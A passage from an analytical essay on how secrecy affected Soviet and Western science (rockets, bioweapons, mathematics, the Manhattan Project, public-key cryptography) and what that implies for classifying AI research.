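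Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were efficient but small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's used five much larger ones. The Americans fired the Saturn's complete first stage on the ground before it flew. To save time and money, the Soviet programme didn't build a stand big enough for this, so the 30 engines first ran together in flight. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, had argued unsuccessfully for a stand.

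The Moon program was short of money because it never had the bomb's priority. Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in nuclear weapons, which led to a huge build-up through the rest of the decade. The armed forces paid for much of the rocket industry, and they had more use for missiles than for a lunar lander.

Secrecy probably did some harm. Critics outside the programme could not object to the missing test stand, and the government could quit without embarrassment because it denied being in the race until 1989. But the R-7 had succeeded under the same rules, with many of the same people, so secrecy is a poor explanation for the difference between the two rockets.

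The secrecy rules may still have done more harm as the technology changed. Alexander notes that a Soviet ministry could once design and make a weapon almost by itself, but that later weapons needed specialists from many organisations. With each added organisation, more people needed information from outside their own compartment. The N1 was a far more complicated rocket than the R-7, so the rules could have added to its troubles, but the known disputes were about engines, money and power.

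### Know-how in the biological weapons programme

The case against secrecy is stronger for biological weapons. The Soviet Union began working on them decades before it signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, and it secretly expanded the work after signing. The programme's managers had to hide it from foreign governments, and they also kept much of it from their own scientists.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that materials and written information are not enough to produce biological weapons. Scientists also need tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. They pass it on by working together, which compartmentalization makes difficult. She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet and American programmes.

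In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of Vector, a laboratory founded near Novosibirsk in the 1970s. Its staff were excellent virologists but had never worked on weapons, and they needed about five years to learn, even with trainers from another Soviet facility. This supports her point about tacit knowledge, but not necessarily her point about secrecy, because Vector did get trainers from outside. She adds that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a nuclear weapons physicist, so the problem is not unique to biology.

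Her evidence about the links between facilities is more relevant. Different teams did the research, production and testing, and when one team had a problem, it often had to go back to the people responsible for an earlier stage. According to her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the Soviet authorities avoided direct links between parts of the programme so that individuals would know little about the whole. Teams that took over a process could read the written instructions but could not easily ask the people who had developed it. She blames this for many of the failures when laboratory work moved into production.

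She puts the programme's cost at about $35 billion over sixty years, some fifty times what the United States spent before it gave up its own weapons in 1969. By the 1960s, she says, the Soviet Union had achieved about as much as the United States, although it had started twenty years earlier. In its last two decades the programme concentrated on genetically engineered agents but failed to turn them into weapons.

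In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated the book with its author. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, asked how such a badly organised programme had accomplished anything. He proposed that its size and fragmentation had helped by protecting scientists from Moscow's interference. He also complained that the book's author never defined success precisely. He wrote that the anthrax that leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city, yet she did not seem to count it as a weapon. Another reviewer, Alex Spelling, said that one could challenge the view that the Soviet and American programmes achieved little, depending on how they were judged.

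Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent is not a weapon until somebody can deliver it reliably, and that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, because the KGB and the Party had people in every facility. She credited the programme's successes to a few directors and politicians who got around its rules. Fragmentation kept their advances from reaching other facilities. This is a good answer to Hymans, since protecting a laboratory from Moscow would not help it learn from others.

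It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to secrecy. Lysenko's campaign had driven out many competent biologists, and the programme also suffered from shortages and political meddling. The American programme had no treaty violation to hide, yet it also disappointed its sponsors because it lacked priority and coordination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley refuses to single out one cause. Secrecy is most plausibly to blame for the failures in moving work from laboratory to factory, where it separated people who needed each other's skills.

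### When secrecy costs little

These four programmes suggest some conditions under which a secret project can do well.

| | Bombs | Rockets to 1961 | Moon landing | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can make every agency cooperate | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| People who need to talk can do so | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Tests quickly expose mistakes | Yes | Yes | Only in flight | Often not |
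| First claim on money and people | Yes | Yes | No | Largely |
| A working example to follow | Yes | Partly | Partly | Few |

A rich project can bear secrecy more easily because it can hire more clerks and pay two teams to do the same work, but the biological programme shows that money isn't enough. A working example saves time, but Korolev had none for his satellite because nobody had launched one before. Talking freely helped the physicists a great deal, whereas Korolev and Glushko talked for years and still could not agree.

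A common authority and good tests are the explanations that best fit the success of the bomb and the rockets. A common authority can make a reluctant agency share information or scarce parts. Tests can catch some of the errors that outside critics would have found if secrecy had not excluded them. A bomb that does not explode is obviously a failure, even if its designers are afraid to say so. In the biological programme, where success was harder to see, frightened scientists often falsified their results.

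These conditions were drawn from the four programmes, so they naturally fit them. The BESM is a slightly more independent check. Its designers had a working example, could talk to one another and could easily measure their machine's speed, but nobody forced the rival ministry to supply memory tubes on time. The delay fits the first row of the table, but rivalry rather than secrecy caused it, and a common authority would have helped an entirely open project just as much.

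A clear test is particularly useful when work is secret. An engineer working in secret can still find out that a rocket doesn't fly, but a theorist who misinterprets a cosmic-ray measurement may have no such test and may depend on other physicists to notice the mistake. Secrecy should therefore do the least damage late in a project, when people know what they are trying to build, and the most in basic research.

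## What do statistical studies and Western secret programmes show?

Basic research is also the kind that economists can study best, because scientists publish it and cite one another. The First World War and the fall of communism suddenly changed what some researchers could read and affected others much less. These upheavals make better natural experiments than the labour-camp letters of 1947, which had no comparison group. Economists could also follow individual researchers through both events, which wasn't possible in the science-city study. But both events concern barriers between countries, and the evidence about barriers between offices in the same country comes mostly from the history of American and British secret programmes.

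### When the German journals stopped arriving

Before the First World War, a chemist at Harvard could read a new issue of the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* about 26 days after it came out in Germany. By 1917 the wait was about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, worked this out from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue. The wait for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners until 1926. Germany sent 174 delegates to the world congress of mathematicians in 1908, but none in 1920 or 1924.

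Iaria and colleagues digitised lists of the world's university professors and collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, so the drop probably happened because they hadn't seen the new papers, not because they refused to cite them.

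Some fields had more to lose than others. When American biochemists cited leading research before the war, 32% of it came from what became the enemy camp, mainly Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%. If isolation reduced output, the biochemists should have done worse than the biologists after 1914. The basic comparison is

(biochemists after − biochemists before) − (biologists after − biologists before)

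where each term is the average number of papers per scientist per year. The subtraction removes anything the war did equally to both groups. The economists made this comparison across many fields and countries at once, using 8,734 scientists. Their estimate implies that American biochemists lost 0.15 papers a year each relative to biologists, or about a third of their output. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and coined fewer of the new scientific terms that later turned up in patents.

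Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%. This suggests that withholding a few outstanding papers can hurt more than withholding many ordinary ones. But the economists identified the top 1% by counting citations over almost a century. A censor reading the manuscripts at the time could not have picked them out, just as the Moscow reviewers could not pick out Petr Ufimtsev's book.

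The study has two weak points. First, fields that had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also declined, by about half as much, and in the main estimate the difference between the two declines could be due to chance (p = 0.136). General wartime disruption therefore remains a possible cause. Stricter comparisons, within the same field and camp, show a clear difference between the two groups for the top 3% and top 5% of research, but still not for the top 1%. Second, the affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Perhaps they had lost students and momentum, or something else was wrong in those fields. However, the result holds when the economists leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allow for each country's war deaths.

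If the estimate is roughly right, Soviet scientists probably lost much in the fields where foreigners led. Copying a foreign journal in Moscow reportedly took longer than Harvard had to wait for its German chemistry journal in the early 1920s. But the barrier of 1914 surprised scientists in the middle of careers built on foreign work, whereas Soviet scientists lived with theirs for decades and could choose subjects that depended less on research abroad.

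Biochemists in 1914 could still talk to colleagues next door, so we can't use the study to measure the effect of a first department or a need-to-know rule. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, has the same limitation. It examines American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries. They could still read Chinese journals, so they had lost partners, and probably also time and nerve, but not access to papers.

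### Books across the Iron Curtain

In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin measured how ideas moved between countries by comparing about 800,000 book translations from before and after the collapse of communism. Translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose about fivefold after the collapse and soon reached the level normal among Western countries. Translations between the languages of communist countries fell by two-thirds.

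This is good evidence that the communist governments had kept out a great many foreign books, but much weaker evidence about science. The total includes novels and books on religion and self-help, and publishers became free to print whatever sold at the same time as censorship ended. Counting titles also gives every book equal weight, but Soviet publishers had been selective, as their quick translations of the main Western computing books show. Many scientists could also read English, so they did not need a translation if they could get the original.

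Western publishers, in turn, translated very few of the Eastern bloc's books on the hard sciences, according to research by Abramitzky and Sin cited in Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Soviet authors often saved their best results for books, so Western readers who relied on translated journals missed some of those results.

### The release of Soviet mathematics

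Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones for more than half a century. In 1936 a press campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals. Victor Kac, who defected in 1977, and his former adviser in Moscow published joint work under the names Gatti and Viniberghi, because the adviser would otherwise have needed permission to publish abroad. Officials opened mathematicians' letters, and phone calls were difficult because Moscow's international exchange had only 16 circuits to the United States.

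Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Chance and great teachers explain much of the difference. Secrecy may explain some of it. The American mathematician Lawrence Shepp told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant working with sensitive data.

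After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of some 12,200 active Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

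So American mathematics should have boomed, particularly in the Soviet specialities. Borjas and Doran used each American mathematician's earlier record to predict their output after 1992, then compared the predictions with what they published.

| Papers a year, 1992–99 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet ones (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
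| Americans whose subjects overlapped least (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans who had the most to learn from the émigrés published about a fifth less than expected. The émigrés' own publications made up much of the shortfall, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance.

Borjas and Doran also write that the influx reduced the average American's output by about a third, but that figure compares someone whose subjects matched the Soviet ones perfectly with someone whose subjects were unrelated to them. Hardly anyone was close to a perfect match. The average American thesis adviser scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which would mean a loss of about 3%.

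The most likely reason for the losses is competition. The émigrés were unusually good, and American universities barely increased the number of posts. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. If an émigré gets a job, the American who would otherwise have got it may stop publishing. Part of the gap may have another cause. The comparison group, which did much better than predicted, worked in typically American fields such as statistics and computer science, and these may have been growing in the 1990s anyway.

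American mathematicians may still have gained from Soviet knowledge. When jobs and journal pages are nearly fixed, the number of papers will stay much the same even if their contents improve. If an excellent Soviet theorem replaces a mediocre American one, mathematics advances, although the number of papers is unchanged and one American is worse off. Citations might have reflected such an improvement, and in a longer comparison they were slightly higher than predicted, but well within the margin of error. The émigrés' doctoral students later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though good advisers may simply attract good students.

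Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the same event to test whether a sudden increase in knowledge leads researchers to specialise and work in larger teams. In theory it should, because each person can master a smaller share of the field. They compared theoretical mathematics papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding those with Soviet authors, in subfields where the Soviets had been strong and subfields where they had been weak. The average team grew from 1.34 to 1.78 authors where the Soviets had been strong and from 1.26 to 1.55 where they had been weak. After adjusting for other differences, they found that teams in the first group grew by an extra 8%. Members of those teams also became more specialised and cited more Soviet work.

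The same thing happened in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The abstract of the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), describes an "influx of new mathematical ideas into western science". However, larger teams aren't necessarily better, and this comparison doesn't measure how fast mathematics advanced.

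Most of the Soviet work that Agrawal and colleagues call "previously hidden" was in journals that anyone could buy, and American organisations had been translating some of those since 1949. After 1990, once Soviet authors could explain their work, Americans cited their pre-1990 papers about 40% more than the earlier trend would suggest. In 1962 NASA provided an embarrassing example of overlooking available work when it announced the discovery of a radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and the reports had already appeared in English translation.

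Much of what the Americans had missed was therefore available but unread, rather than secret. The Soviet government shares the blame with Western readers, because it kept its mathematicians from giving the talks through which people learn what is worth reading. These studies measure what outsiders gained when the isolation ended, not how it had harmed Soviet mathematicians, who had built some of the best schools in the world while isolated. Pure mathematics may suffer less from isolation than any other subject, since it needs no equipment and one careful reader can check a proof.

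### Need to know in the Manhattan Project

Daniel Gross came closer to measuring the effects of secrecy itself. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered the inventors in about 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all the orders soon after the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, but that other inventors built on it less and fewer of the inventions reached the market. Officials chose the inventions for their military value, so these inventions might have fared differently from others even without the orders, and patents record only some of what engineers learn from each other. Because the government could still use the secret inventions, the study is better evidence of the loss to everyone else than of the loss to the war effort.

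The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, is the best-known Western case of how secrecy affects work inside a single project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, wrote in his memoirs that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium without being told what it was for.

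Compartmentalization does not seem to have hurt routine work. At Oak Ridge, young women recruited locally, many of them straight from high school, watched dials and turned knobs to run the electromagnetic machines that enriched uranium. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled that they outproduced the physicists who had designed the machines, and won a contest between the two groups, because the physicists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

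Secrecy did more harm when the work required judgement. Richard Feynman, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, later described a group of army technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the calculations were for, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began working at night and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. Such before-and-after measurements are rare, but this one comes from a good storyteller speaking thirty years later. The technicians also learned to run several problems through the machines at once, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

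Secrecy could also be dangerous. A colleague of Feynman's found that the staff at Oak Ridge did not know how to store enriched uranium safely. The officers in charge knew roughly how much would make a bomb, but they did not know that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller amount hazardous. According to Feynman, the army wanted to keep the staff ignorant and gave way only when Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety.

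Los Alamos itself worked differently, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that the scientists there needed to discuss the whole problem. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber began a course of lectures for new arrivals by telling them they were building a bomb. All scientific staff with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium, though Groves disliked it. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would detonate too early in the gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. He could move people quickly in part because they already understood the problem.

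This arrangement resembled the one at Arzamas-16, but the people Los Alamos trusted with the whole problem included the spy Klaus Fuchs. Stricter compartments would have limited what some spies could learn, but they would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because his own work was on the implosion method.

Poor communication between agencies caused problems in America too. The US Navy had its own method of enriching uranium, which used the tendency of lighter atoms to drift towards heat, but the Manhattan Project had little contact with the Navy's team. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned how far the team had got and realised that its uranium, though only slightly enriched, could make the machines at Oak Ridge more productive if fed into them. Groves had a plant running within months and later regretted not building it earlier. By one estimate, the plant brought the uranium bomb forward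 by about a week.

Departmental secrecy probably contributed, but it does not fully explain this case. Groves had visited the Navy's laboratory in 1942, and his advisers had reviewed the method and rejected it because it could not enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade. They missed the possibility of combining it with another method, which a person who knew about both was more likely to see.

The physicist Leo Szilard claimed in 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the American bomb by more than a year. He had been one of the first to propose the bomb, but he also detested Groves, who ran the project and had wanted to lock him up. Groves thought compartmentalization made people work faster by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither claim can be tested, but Szilard's estimate is hard to believe for the period when Groves was in charge, because the project succeeded in under three years.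 It is easier to believe for 1940 and 1941, when few people had the information and the American effort was small and slow.

### A classified community

Before Groves arrived, American physicists had tried a compromise. By mid-1940 they were voluntarily withholding their papers on nuclear fission from journals while sending copies to other American researchers in the field. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for the officials who classify the US Energy Department's information, thinks this probably helped national security. One of the withheld results showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist tested impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding the American result mattered, because other German scientists suspected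 the impurities and the army considered pure graphite too expensive.

After the war, the national laboratories, which did much of the American government's nuclear research, made such habits formal. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" with its own secret conferences and publications. A physicist could submit a paper to a secret journal, present it at a secret meeting and hear objections from cleared colleagues at other laboratories. Interlocking committees had members from several laboratories, who carried news between them. Westwick calls the scientists' acceptance of secrecy pragmatic and patriotic.

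American research on controlled fusion had such a community. From 1952 the groups at Princeton, Los Alamos and Livermore met at secret conferences. At one of these, in 1954, Edward Teller argued that hot gas would burst out of many of the magnetic containers his colleagues were designing, much as a stretched rubber band slips off a curved surface. His colleagues had to reconsider several machines. Sergei Vavilov had found that secret Soviet physics lacked this sort of criticism.

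However, only scientists with clearances could take part in this exchange, and universities that might have contributed had few of them. When the American, British and Soviet governments opened most of their fusion research in 1958, the scientists found that all three countries had been trying similar devices and meeting similar instabilities. Each country had spent money making many of the same mistakes. Exchange among a few hundred cleared scientists is much better than none, but it excludes others who may have the ideas they need.

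It also depended on whether the rules allowed people to meet. In ordinary laboratories, a few well-connected people, whom sociologists call gatekeepers, often bring in outside news and pass it on to colleagues in conversation. Quist reports that classified laboratories seemed to have no such system and relied mainly on written reports. Two scientists in the same organisation, with the same clearance, might be unable to discuss a problem because one lacked a need to know. American officials also complained, in 1949 and again in 1970, that secrecy made it hard to recruit good scientists.

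Quist concludes that classification slows progress "in all areas of science and technology". His evidence is mostly the opinion of experienced people, including a 1946 report on American wartime science, which said that the enemy had often discovered guarded techniques independently and that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production". These opinions deserve some weight because many of the people had run secret programmes and had no reason to belittle them. But they were also scientists arguing for the freedom to publish, and none of them gave a figure for the delay.

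Some physicists disagreed at the time. After American and Soviet nuclear scientists met in Geneva in 1955 to exchange information, Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that it would be very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything the Americans knew while the Americans remained ignorant of Soviet discoveries. Quist accepts that delaying an adversary can justify secrecy despite its drawbacks, and thinks the case is strongest for weapons of mass destruction.

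### A discovery that waited for users

Two groups made the same discovery, one secretly within British intelligence and one in public, so we can compare what happened next. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armies sent by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts and protects communications, argued in a secret report that sharing a key wasn't necessary in principle. The receiver could publish a method of locking messages that only the receiver could unlock. Ellis was inspired by an American wartime report on scrambling telephone calls, which had reached him through the two countries' secret exchange of papers.

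Ellis could not find a mathematical function that would do this, and for more than three years neither could his colleagues. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n = pq. The sender turns the message into a number m and sends the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n. Anyone who knows p and q can recover m, but finding them from n is extremely slow if the primes are large enough. Cocks was at home, where the rules did not let him write down anything about his work, so he kept the answer in his head until morning.

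The public discovery went faster once it started. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in November 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key. By the following April, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had found a system much like the one Cocks had invented. Getting from the question to this answer took nearly four years at GCHQ and about five months in public, or a little more counting from when the MIT group first saw a draft. Cocks had a background in number theory that Ellis lacked. When a question is published, people with the right background can come across it without anyone having to hire them first.

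This is only one pair of discoveries, and the public researchers worked a few years later, when computers were cheaper and more people wanted to use them for private messages. But the discoveries differed much more in what followed than in their timing. GCHQ made little use of its invention because it already had couriers and staff to manage keys, and the calculations were too slow for the equipment of 1973. The method was most valuable to people without couriers, such as a customer sending a card number to an unfamiliar shop, and GCHQ did not serve such people. The public version became one of the foundations of secure communication on the internet.

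GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Secrecy had not slowed the Americans at Stanford and MIT much, since they did not need the British result, but it had kept British companies from developing the method first. It is harder to say whether secrecy protected anything, because a government that reads other people's messages has a reason to delay good codes. If that was the aim, keeping Cocks's solution secret delayed them by about three and a half years.

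## Does the Soviet case support keeping AI research unclassified?

The Soviet case only partly supports keeping AI research unclassified. It is good evidence that classifying the research would slow the country that did it, but it doesn't show that this country would fall behind, because that also depends on how much its rivals had been learning from it. The Soviet Union usually borrowed more from the West than the West borrowed from it, so it is a poor guide to what a leading country might gain from secrecy. The question is now a practical one, since in late 2026 the American government was considering security clearances for one kind of AI research, the search for weaknesses in codes.

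The argument against classification has three steps:

1. Classification cuts the exchange of results among researchers.
2. Researchers who exchange fewer results make slower progress.
3. So a country that classifies its AI research loses ground to its rivals.

The Soviet evidence that secrecy reduces scientific exchange is overwhelming. The evidence that less exchange slows research is weaker but still fairly good, though some of the best comes from the First World War. The conclusion that secrecy makes a country lose ground also requires assuming that secrecy slows that country more than it slows others.

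### The Soviet Union as a warning

Few opponents of controls on AI research seem to use the Soviet case, but American physicists used it in the 1980s. Their own government had been trying since 1980 to block the presentation of some unclassified papers at open meetings and to limit foreigners' access to university laboratories. In *The peril of curbing scientific freedom*, Marshak (1984), then president of the American Physical Society, asked why the Soviet Union depended so heavily on Western technology when it had excellent science teaching, creative scientists and generous research funding. He called its experimental science "scandalously bad" and blamed this largely on barriers to communication among Soviet scientists.

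Marshak sensibly ruled out talent and money as explanations but did not account for poor instruments, which hurt experimenters most. Soviet mathematicians, who needed no instruments, did outstanding work despite many of the same barriers, so equipment probably mattered at least as much as secrecy.

Edward Teller, who had spent much of his career on secret weapons research, wanted nearly all American secrets declassified after one year. In Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* (1982), he argued that secrecy had hurt the Soviet Union because junior scientists, who were less involved, contributed less. The Americans led in high-technology industry, and he thought that hiding their progress slowed them down and that openness would let them advance too fast for the Soviets to follow. But Teller also believed that the Soviets were probably ahead in some military fields and already knew things that Americans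 would discover in the next three years. If he was right, the more secretive country was ahead in the most secret work, which counts against his argument.

Recent opponents of controls mostly rely on evidence other than the Soviet case. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) cites American disputes, including the one over the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt messages while letting the government hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave it up. This is a good example of an outsider catching a mistake that officials had missed, but it is weak evidence about how fast a secret programme advances.

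Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, bases her argument on cryptographers' practice of trusting a code after many people have tried and failed to break it. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a dangerous result but objects to slowing down the research itself.

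David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, makes a related argument about products. He warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut the strategy of winning a global AI race through innovation. The Soviet evidence has little bearing on this argument, because restricting who can use a model does not stop its developers from talking to each other.

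### The case for secrecy

Writers on AI policy also discuss the Soviet Union as a country that stole secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. Ord (2022) compares several countries' bomb programmes to find out when secrecy worked, failed or backfired. Both works are mainly about what a rival can take, which people who argue against classification tend to neglect.

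Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in 2024. "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, claims that the leading Chinese AI laboratories will in effect be in San Francisco and London, because China can take what the companies there discover. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard the secrets of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, as closely as the plans for a new bomber or submarine. He accepted that this would slow research, but thought the country would do better to keep an advantage that grew at 90% of its former speed than to have all of it stolen.

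On that view, secrecy would slow research but still be worth it, which is a direct answer to the Soviet warning. The view depends on guesses that the slowdown would be about 10% and that rivals would otherwise get nearly everything.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for a more limited kind of secrecy. They call for better protection of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system, largely to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. But they oppose a crash programme to build superhuman AI in secret, because they expect rival governments to discover and sabotage it.

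Secrecy might also make AI development safer. If every laboratory publishes its methods, competitors stay close together, and a developer in a close race may accept a greater risk of disaster to avoid coming second. But openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. A compromise would be to keep the methods for building more powerful systems secret but let outsiders work on safety and supervise the developers' plans.

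Some of the disagreement is about how long secrecy should last. Aschenbrenner's chapter quotes Teller's account of an argument with Niels Bohr before the Second World War. Teller and his colleagues wanted to continue their nuclear fission research without publishing it, so that the Nazis would not learn of the results. Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Teller supported secrecy then and disliked it in 1982, which is consistent if secrets are worth keeping only for a short time. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz held a similar view. According to *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, he thought that secrecy could be a very effective weapon in the short term, but that a country which kept it up would slowly lose its gains as scientific exchange suffered and corruption spread where outsiders could not see it.

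The Soviet record gives only loose support for keeping AI research unclassified. The secret bomb and rocket programmes succeeded quickly, and Soviet computing was behind from the start. But the secrecy rules kept growing long after there was any good reason for many of them. Anyone who wants AI secrecy for only a few years should explain who will end it, because the Soviet state found it much easier to classify a document than to review it later.

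### A slower country can still pull ahead

An invented example shows why the argument against classification is incomplete. Suppose Country A advances by 10 units a year in AI and Country B by 9, and that B gets 3 of its 9 units from A's published papers, former employees and stolen files. A's lead grows by 1 unit a year. If A classifies its research and this halves what B gets from A, B advances by 7.5 units a year.

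| How much secrecy slows A | A's yearly advance | B's yearly advance | Yearly change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrecy | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| 0% | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 15% | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

If secrecy slows A by less than 15%, A advances more slowly than before but pulls away from B faster. Between 15% and 25%, the lead still grows, but less than it would have done without secrecy. Above 25%, the lead shrinks. In general, secrecy improves A's lead when

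c × a < k × b

where a is A's pace without secrecy, c is the share of that pace it loses, b is what B borrows, and k is the share of the borrowing that secrecy stops. Here k × b is 1.5 units, which is 15% of A's 10.

Even if secrecy slows A's research by 10%, as Aschenbrenner was willing to accept, it helps A. But if B's spies are so good that classification stops only a tenth of the borrowing, secrecy hurts A once it slows A's research by more than 3%. The result also changes if A learns from B. Suppose 2 of A's 10 units come from B's publications, and B responds to A's secrecy by no longer publishing. A then advances by 8 units and its lead grows by only half a unit a year, even if its own secrecy rules don't slow its research at all.

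People often measure a lead in months, which makes secrecy look a little better. If A is 5 units ahead, B moving at 9 units a year needs almost seven months to reach A's present position, but at 7.5 units a year it needs eight. A's lead in months can therefore grow even when its lead in units does not.

The Soviet Union was usually behind in computing, so it gained little by hiding its computers. A country that leads in AI has more to protect, but evidence from the 1980s suggests that it has to be careful about what it restricts. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a National Academies expert panel, found a substantial flow of American products, processes and ideas to the Soviet Union, but concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the problem. Classifying university research would have hindered American research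 without taking much away from the Soviets.

Nobody has measured these numbers for AI. American biochemists' output fell by about a third after 1914, when they lost the foreign research they depended on. American AI researchers could still read Chinese papers if their own work became classified, so the biochemists' loss is not comparable and does not show that secrecy would cause a loss far greater than 25%.

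### What AI developers keep secret

AI companies already withhold much of their research without any government order. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

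AI companies keep research from their competitors for commercial reasons, and some of those competitors are American. If two American companies solve the same problem separately because neither will tell the other, the country wastes effort much as the Soviet Union did when its ministries hid their work from each other. But each company has a strong reason to do the work well, and its researchers can talk freely among themselves unless the company separates them too.

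Companies also decide case by case whether to publish. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks found with the company's AI system. One seriously weakened HAWK, a scheme for signing messages that was meant to resist future quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither threatened any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

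In December the company was more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

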